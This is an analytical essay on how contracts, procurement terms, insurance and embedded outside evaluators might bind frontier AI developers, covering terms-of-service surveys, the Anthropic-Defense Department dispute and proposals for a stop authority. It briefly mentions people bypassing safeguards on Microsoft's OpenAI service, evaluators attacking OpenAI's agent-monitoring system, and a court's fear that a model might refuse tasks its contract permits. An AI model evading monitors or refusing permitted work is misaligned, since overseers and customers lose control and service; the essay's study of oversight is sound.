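In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied 86 generative AI products to find out how widespread such terms are. They drew the products from a venture capital firm's list of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to track, leaving out those that relied heavily on private contracts or raised different copyright issues. They collected the terms between January and May 2025.

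At least two research assistants read and hand-coded each set of terms, and Newman and Sawicki resolved any differences. The assistants looked for sixteen kinds of dispute clause, which limit access to the courts, eliminate certain claims, give the company a procedural advantage or reduce what a successful claimant can recover. They coded copyright clauses separately.

| Clause | Share of the 86 products |
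|---|---|
| Disclaims or limits warranties | 97.7% |
| Excludes some categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Lets one side change the terms without the other's consent | 96.5% |
| Aims to bar negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Caps or fixes damages | 83.7% |
| Chooses where disputes take place | 81.4% |
| Cancels earlier promises (merger clause) | 67.4% |
| Provides for arbitration | 54.7% |
| Waives class actions | 51.2% |

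The figure for negligence matters most because no other tort clearly applies to AI developers yet, but it includes clauses of very different strength. Some products' terms disclaim all liability, while Claude's state that use of the service is "solely at your own risk". Newman and Sawicki think it is unclear whether courts would enforce the broadest clauses.

Arbitration was less common than in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries, which found it in 66% of cases. The working paper isn't entirely consistent about the figure for its own sample, which a footnote gives as 51%. It also counts caps as liquidated damages, although a cap sets only a maximum. Of the products with such a clause, 41 combined a fixed sum with the amount the user had paid, and another seven used only a fixed sum, between $50 and $500.

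The copyright clauses were also one-sided. Most products let users own what the model produced, but 73 took a licence to whatever users submitted, and 75 required users to indemnify the company. Only two, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, offered to cover users against claims that the output infringed copyright. If a jury awarded $30,000 for each of ten infringing outputs, the company could demand $300,000 from the user who typed the prompts. Newman and Sawicki accept that companies would be reluctant to bankrupt their own customers, but point out that a trustee collecting money owed to a failed company might have to pursue them. OpenAI's current terms demand an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, so an individual ChatGPT user doesn't face this risk.

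Newman and Sawicki's main concern for individuals is the combined effect of the clauses. A user subject only to the clauses that most products share could not go to court or claim negligence. She would have to bring her case where the company chose, and would probably recover no more than $100 if she won. Many people with good claims would give up, including some who wrongly believed that an unenforceable clause bound them.

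Character AI, Inflection AI and Adept AI each stopped developing foundation models after deals with Google, Microsoft and Amazon respectively. If those deals broke competition law, the start-ups had little reason to sue because they had been paid to agree, and federal agencies had brought no case over AI markets. Users could have sued instead, but all three start-ups' terms required arbitration and waived class actions.

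Newman and Sawicki also expect arbitration to harm the legal system. American judges adapt old law to new technology one case at a time, and legislatures often respond to their rulings. Congress passed the Clayton Act of 1914, for example, after a series of Supreme Court decisions that favoured defendants in competition cases. Arbitrators usually decide in private and set no precedent, so neither judges nor legislators learn much from their decisions. That could delay answers to questions such as whether an AI model is a "product". However, state attorneys general and people who never accepted the terms can still take such questions to court, as the recent suits against OpenAI show.

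The survey is limited evidence about frontier developers. It gives a small image generator the same weight as ChatGPT, and it measures how often companies use these clauses, not how many claims the clauses prevent.

Newman and Sawicki doubt that clearer disclosure would help, because an earlier study found that only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms. They want legislatures or agencies to void the most one-sided clauses. A Senate bill from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, but only for a new claim over the misuse of personal and other covered data. It would not change liability caps, so a claimant could win in court and still receive only $100.

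Voiding a clause might not be enough either. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most clauses that stop employees from joining competitors, yet employers kept putting them in contracts and workers kept obeying them. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest fines or a presumption of liability, particularly for companies that combine several one-sided clauses. These reforms would make it easier for customers to sue over duties that developers already have, but they wouldn't create a duty to test models.

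### Can developers enforce their rules for users?

The standard terms contain much more about how customers must behave than about what developers must do. Developers prohibit uses such as harassment and disinformation, and many forbid customers from training a competing model on the output. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared five providers' terms and found that they varied substantially in strictness. Developers sometimes present these rules to policymakers as a safeguard against misuse, but Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that courts may well refuse to enforce them.

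Their first reason is that developers probably don't own a copyright in what they are trying to control. A copyright licence gives permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so without a copyright there is nothing to license. American copyright law requires a human author, which excludes much of what a model produces, and OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the output to the user. A court could also treat a model's weights as purely functional, which would leave them unprotected because copyright covers creative expression and not methods or procedures.

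A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which have no copyright protection. In 2022 another, in New York, held that copyright law pre-empted a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. If other courts follow the Genius decision, a ban on training competing models looks vulnerable to pre-emption, because it tries to stop people copying material that copyright law leaves free. A ban on harassment has a better chance of surviving because it is about conduct. Henderson and Lemley still expect most "responsible use" terms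 to be hard to enforce.

Privity is another obstacle, since the terms bind only people who accept them. If a user posts a model's answers online and a competitor collects them for training, the competitor has not accepted the terms. The same problem arises when someone obtains a copy of published weights without dealing with the developer.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for money or an injunction to enforce these terms, despite plenty of opportunities. People used openly available image models to make sexual images of others without their consent, which almost all the licences prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney eventually sued some of the websites responsible, but no developer did. Nobody sued over the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on OpenAI's output. Perhaps the closest case was Microsoft's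 December 2024 suit against people who had used stolen credentials to get around the safeguards on its OpenAI service. But Microsoft relied mainly on computer misuse and racketeering laws, so the case was a poor test of the terms themselves.

Developers also don't always back their rules with technical limits. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where the terms prohibited that use. Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly and are wary of laws that depend on private licences. One such law, California's AI Transparency Act, requires developers to make licensees keep the feature that puts a hidden label in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled it.

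These objections mostly concern developers' control over other people. A developer's own promise to test a model before release would not depend on copyright, so the same weaknesses would not stop a customer from enforcing it.

### When courts refuse to enforce a term

American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. In California the claimant must show both an unfair process, such as pressure or hidden wording, and an unfairly harsh result, though strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. Take-it-or-leave-it terms usually help to prove an unfair process, and the claimant can add that there are few other developers to choose from. A $100 cap on compensation for a serious injury might prove a harsh result. A company that lost $40 million would find it harder to persuade a judge, because courts usually expect businesses to protect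 themselves.

Class waivers are especially hard to challenge when they are in an arbitration clause. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California's courts treated many class waivers in consumer contracts as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode that rule. An arbitration clause is more vulnerable if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes. In *Johnson v. Continental Finance* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one because the company's power to change it at will made its promise illusory. OpenAI lets users reject changes to its arbitration terms, which makes this argument harder to use against it.

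A California statute also prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In April 2025 the state's Supreme Court applied it to a dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer. The court held that the statute also invalidates caps on damages for wilful injury, even between businesses, but that companies can still limit their liability for breach of contract alone. A developer therefore couldn't rely on its cap if it deliberately injured a customer, but it probably could if it deliberately broke a promise to test a model and did nothing else wrong.

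European consumers have more protection. Under the EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993, a term the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains binding. The directive lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury, some compulsory arbitration clauses, and terms that let the company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. Judges must consider fairness even if the consumer doesn't raise it, and consumer organisations can challenge standard terms before anyone has suffered a loss.

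Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses a similar test. A business also cannot exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, or limit its liability for death or injury caused by negligence. It can cap other claims over careless service at the price the consumer paid, but only if the cap is fair. A separate rule makes arbitration clauses automatically unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000. A British subscriber who defeated OpenAI's cap would still have to prove that OpenAI had provided the service carelessly. She would have little basis for arguing that her subscription obliged OpenAI to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

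These consumer rules would not help the business that lost $40 million. In England, though, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts review many standard terms between businesses for reasonableness. If a company has capped its liability at a particular sum, the court considers the company's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In 1996 the Court of Appeal refused to let a software supplier with £50 million of insurance rely on a £100,000 cap after an error in its program cost St Albans council far more. If English law governed the contract, a large developer might have similar trouble defending a $60,000 cap. But a judge could also ask why a customer with $40 million at stake had not bought insurance.

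## Can large customers, investors, cloud providers and insurers impose safety conditions?

Individual subscribers have to accept a frontier developer's standard terms, but some other parties can refuse them. Developers need cloud providers, investors, insurers and large customers, any of which can ask for safety promises in return. Such deals satisfy the legal requirement of consideration, and both sides can afford lawyers. In the best-documented cases, though, these parties have used their bargaining power mostly for other purposes.

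### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

For several years, Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on what OpenAI's models could do. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology, but those rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements. In 2019 OpenAI announced only that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition would be hard for a judge to apply because it doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform or how to measure "most" work.

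The 2023 agreement reportedly had a more concrete test. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to apply than the charter's, but profit is a poor measure of capability, since a popular chatbot with modest abilities might earn $100 billion. It is a worse measure of danger, since a model that could design a pathogen might earn nothing.

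Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause by declaring AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. OpenAI had an interest in doing so, because a declaration would have freed it from Microsoft's claims. Under the new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration. The agreement also limited what Microsoft would lose. Its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would still end with AGI, but its rights to the models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI.

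An independent panel was a clear improvement on letting one party decide. However, OpenAI's announcement said the panel would check a declaration by OpenAI, and did not mention any power for the panel to start an inquiry itself. A safety clause without that power would have a serious defect, because a developer that profits from carrying on has little reason to declare that its own model has become dangerous.

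In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining whether it had been achieved, but in April they apparently abandoned both. Under the new agreement, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Simon Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

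Dates and a cap work for dividing revenue because both companies can plan around them. They don't work for safety, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on the year. A better precedent is the term in the October 2025 agreement that would subject Microsoft's models to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration. Companies can count computation, but it is a rough proxy that can quickly go out of date, as shown by the small reasoning models that Senate Bill 1047 would have missed. A safety clause could combine a compute threshold with a list of named tests, and let an outside evaluator begin the tests without waiting for the developer to declare anything.

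### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold one of its customers, the U.S. Defense Department, to limits on using Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

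In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. Lawfare reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

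On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because the second treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

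On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

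Michael has since defended the designation by arguing that weapons developers are in the department's supply chain, so Anthropic is a risk to that supply chain if they cannot use Claude for weapons work. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he made this argument to CNBC in November. It also reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so the department evidently could not replace them immediately.

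The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
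| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |
| Later position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

In San Francisco, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had deployed it, and the department tested each new version before using it. She found no record of any supply chain concern about Anthropic before the February ultimatum. In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. She also rejected Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, because no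 statute authorised it.

The Washington court applied a different statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department believed its contract allowed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals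 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies can still buy it.

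OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. By OpenAI's account, the agreement permits all lawful uses, and its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons refer largely to existing law and department policy. OpenAI also said it would keep running its own safety systems on the models. A limit that repeats the law might give OpenAI a contract claim if the government breaks that law, but it prohibits very little that the law allows. Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Lawfare cautions that nobody can tell whether such limits are enforceable without knowing how the parties structured the contract.

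### What the dispute suggests about binding developers

Both cases were about whether the government had lawfully punished Anthropic for insisting on its usage limits, and neither court enforced the limits themselves. In March, Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction that expressly left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to another provider. Anthropic's only real way to defend its terms was to refuse to sell on any others. Similarly, the main power of a customer that wants safety promises from a developer is to refuse to buy.

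That power varies with the customer. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the designation would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Very few private customers could threaten a comparable loss. The January memo shows how the government might use this leverage for safety. If one official can have "any lawful use" language put in every AI contract within 180 days, another could add a clause requiring outside tests before release. The developer would then owe the tests to a customer it could hardly afford to lose. A smaller buyer, such as a hospital chain, would probably have to join with others to get the same clause.

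A customer would also struggle to find out whether the developer had kept its promise, because it cannot see the developer's training runs or internal tests, just as Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude. The contract would therefore need to let the customer inspect records or require the developer to deliver an outside evaluator's report. Anthropic's "constitution", its published principles for Claude's behaviour, would not have solved this problem. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* observes that the constitution played no role in the dispute, because Anthropic acknowledges that the document does not govern military deployments.

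The form of a condition also affects whether a developer will accept it. Michael objected that the department would have to call Anthropic for permission in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A developer would probably object just as strongly to needing a customer's permission in the middle of a training run. It might be more willing to accept tests with fixed pass marks, agreed before training starts.

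The Washington ruling could also make some safety promises more expensive. If an investor required a developer to train its models to refuse certain military tasks, the developer might lose defence contracts by complying. A promise to test models before release is much less likely to have this effect, because it doesn't restrict how the department can use a released model.

### Are procurement terms a substitute for public law?

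In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but thinks a private company should not be the one to set them. The public did not elect Anthropic's leaders and cannot remove them. A new chief executive could quietly revise the terms, and shareholders may press for that if the terms are costly. Gantt also doubts that Anthropic could enforce them, because it could not monitor classified uses and federal judges would be very reluctant to restrict a president's military operations.

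An April ruling gives the last point some support. When the Washington court declined to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that defers to the department this much would be unlikely to order it to stop using Claude in an operation because of a clause in a usage policy.

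AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, supported the government in the Washington case but agrees with Gantt that a vendor should not set these limits. It argues that a company can decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

The pragmatic argument for contractual limits is that Congress may take years to act, and a contract can do some good in the meantime. Gantt answers that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than an obvious lack of it, because voters and legislators have less reason to demand a statute if a contract appears to have solved the problem. His example is the Church Committee, whose exposure of domestic surveillance by the CIA and FBI in the 1970s led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

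That example shows that exposure can produce legislation, but not that private limits prevent it. Gantt accepts that the Anthropic dispute generated huge publicity. He argues more convincingly that it did so only because the department refused the terms, and that if it had agreed, they would have taken effect without anyone noticing. Publishing the terms would partly solve this problem. The parties could also agree that their clause will end when a statute covers the same use, which would make it harder to present the contract as a permanent solution.

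The democratic objection is much weaker when the contract restrains a developer. A clause requiring OpenAI to test a model before release does not decide what an elected government may do with the model. Gantt's concern about durability still applies, because the parties can waive a testing clause. Even Anthropic seems to prefer legislation for the largest questions. When the government forced it to disable its newest models in June 2026, the company argued that such limits should be set through a transparent statutory process.

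### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can write safety conditions into its contracts with AI developers. For example, a contract could require an evaluator's report before any training run above a certain size, and let the provider suspend the servers without a court order if the report doesn't arrive. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler about a day after warning it over violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. This ability to act quickly makes cloud contracts unusually attractive for enforcing safety promises, because releasing a model is hard to undo.

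OpenAI's announcement of its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, its cloud provider and a 27% shareholder, describes two terms that resemble safety conditions. Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", and OpenAI could publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria". OpenAI didn't explain either phrase. The guardrails seem to restrict Microsoft's use of the models more than OpenAI's conduct, and the capability criteria may have been meant to protect Microsoft's business. Cloud contracts are mostly confidential, so other providers may have stricter, undisclosed terms.

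Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review major releases. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud provider, tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it, as Microsoft later acknowledged. A cloud provider that sells products based on a developer's models has nearly the same reasons to hurry as the developer does.

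A provider that only rents out computers has less to gain from an early release, but it still doesn't want to lose the customer. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Suspending a customer of that size would put far more revenue at risk than suspending Parler did. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which made it easier for OpenAI to switch providers. A condition from a single provider would therefore be most effective during a training run, when moving to other computers would cause a long delay.

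### Investors

Investors can pay in instalments and make each one depend on a safety condition. They have already attached other kinds of demanding conditions. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, it reserved the right to cut the total to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. Investors could have tied the same $20 billion to outside testing, and OpenAI would have had an equally strong reason to comply.

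Most investors have little reason to ask for safety conditions. If a failed test delays a release, the developer loses revenue and the investors' shares lose value. A catastrophe would also hurt them, but they can lose only what they invested, and the public would bear the remaining losses. An investor with holdings across the whole economy could lose more in a catastrophe, and might accept a delay at one company to protect the others. A charitable foundation might accept one to serve its mission.

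Lenders are a more natural source of conditions. They don't share in the extra profit from an early release, and loan agreements routinely contain promises about how the borrower will run its business. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can often demand early repayment. But the lender can also waive the breach for a fee, and it probably will if the borrower can still repay the loan.

A large private investor has its best opportunity to ask for safety terms before a developer lists on a stock exchange, while the company still needs its money. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Someone who buys its shares on the market cannot negotiate a testing clause, although shareholders may have claims against the directors. Terms agreed before a listing would also have to survive it, since investors often give up their special contractual rights at that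 point.

### Insurers

An insurer's incentives are closer to the public's, because it gains nothing when a developer releases a model a month early and has to pay if the model causes an insured loss. It can ask about testing before offering cover, charge careful developers less, and make certain precautions a condition of payment.

In 2025 and 2026, however, many insurers tried to avoid covering AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves a business with more of the risk, which may make it more careful. But the insurer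 then has no reason to inspect the business's AI systems, because it won't pay for their failures.

Some specialists, by contrast, began offering cover for AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling insurance through the Lloyd's of London market for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the system to establish a baseline. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. These arrangements come closest to the private certification described earlier, since a business that fails the assessment may not get cover. But they mostly concern businesses that sell or use AI products, and a chatbot misquoting a refund policy is much easier to insure against than a frontier model helping someone make a biological weapon.

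The amount of cover available to frontier developers seems small for the risks involved. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources disputed the figure. A low limit weakens an insurer's interest in safety much as a liability cap weakens a developer's. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion in damage, and a $10 million safety measure would halve the risk. The measure would prevent an average of $150 million in damage a year, but it would save an insurer with a $300 million limit only $150,000 a year, too little to fund a premium discount that would persuade the developer to pay for it.

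An insurance condition also does not stop a developer from releasing a model. If the developer skips a required test, the insurer may be able to refuse a later claim, which could leave victims with less money to recover. But under English law, the Insurance Act 2015 generally prevents an insurer from relying on a broken condition if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A developer that skipped a biological weapons test could therefore still claim for an unrelated cyber attack.

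A developer that finds an insurer's conditions too strict can usually go without cover. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. A large customer or lender could require the developer to have insurance, but cover for the worst risks is scarce. American nuclear operators carry large policies, currently $500 million for each site, and share the cost of a bigger accident through an industry-wide pool, but they do so because federal law requires it.

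## Could a contract give outside evaluators the power to stop a developer?

Customers and insurers would struggle to enforce a safety promise because they can't see what a developer does before it releases a model. Embedded evaluators might be able to see this. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team would report incidents and assess both the finished models and how they are trained. It would also check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic immediately committed to this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a good idea and said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO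 Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Neither company offered its evaluators the power to stop anything. Amodei wanted evaluators mainly so that outsiders could verify any promise to slow down. In June he had called for a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He made that proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as part of binding regulation modelled on aviation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But nothing in contract law prevents a developer from giving an evaluator a similar power.

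### What Anthropic has agreed with its evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic's staff can discuss other subjects with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

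Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms seem to be a concession, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

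METR's next big report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The right to redact was also wider than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, though the two may come from separate agreements. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the original commitment excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact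 with reality", because developers have intellectual property to protect.

Payment terms differ between evaluators. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford to refuse payment because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is a more awkward case because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other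 significant business with the developers they assess.

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with companies influenced how it ran a pilot assessment. For example, it let participants leave silently and was slow to contest redactions. METR has still criticised developers. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. But this finding did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

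The rules on dismissing the evaluator are probably the most important part of a contract that grants a stop authority, the power to halt a defined act such as a release. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Unless a contract provides otherwise, a company that grants open-ended access can usually end it, and at most has to give reasonable notice. A developer that disliked a stop could then replace the person who ordered it. The contract could prevent this by appointing the evaluator for a fixed period and allowing dismissal only by an outside body and only for serious misconduct.

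OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise, published in October, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Such visits are useful, but evaluators can't stop a training run that starts after they leave.

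In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation requiring embedded evaluators at frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that the company hoped to "formalize over time".

### A proposal for a supervisor with a stop authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues think embedded evaluators are a good start but want to turn them into supervisors. They argue that bank supervisors succeed for three reasons that Anthropic's plan leaves out. The bank doesn't pay them directly, they can escalate a concern through known stages, and they can ultimately order the bank to act. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues outlined a contract that would add all three:

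1. Developers pay into a pooled fund that an independent body administers, so that no developer pays its own supervisors.
2. A supervisor who finds a problem takes it to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, and then to the independent body. Each stage has a time limit.
3. If that fails, the supervisor can halt any action on a short published list. The suggested list covers starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).
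4. In an emergency the supervisor can order a short stop immediately, which only the independent body can extend.
5. The developer has a fast right of appeal. If anyone overrides a stop, the supervisors publish that person's name and reasons.
6. The stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign does not have to halt alone.

The person who holds the stop authority would not report to the developer's chief executive, and the developer could not dismiss them.

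Nobody has tried this proposal. Three of its authors work on decision-review tools and could benefit if developers adopted it. Rosenbacke and colleagues support it with fifty older examples, from football referees to the two-key rule for nuclear weapons, which they describe as illustrations rather than proof that the idea would work for AI. They aren't asking developers to sign such a contract yet. For now, they want each company to publish who inside it can stop a model, and how long it takes to build each new system compared with checking it.

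The proposal doesn't specify its most difficult terms: how large a training run must be, which capabilities count, how much evidence a stop requires and how many developers must sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a low threshold would disrupt safe work and a high one would allow dangerous work. They also warn that a developer could negotiate a list of stoppable actions that never applies in practice.

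The independent body's role is confused. The draft terms describe five to seven people who would judge companies' public answers about who is in control, but would not regulate anyone or inspect models. Yet under the proposed contract, the same body would hear a supervisor's most serious concerns and decide whether to extend an emergency stop on a model worth billions of dollars. It could hardly do that well without technical staff and access to the evidence. Its funding rules are more practical. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the body would need at least five contributors, which could include investors if too few developers joined.

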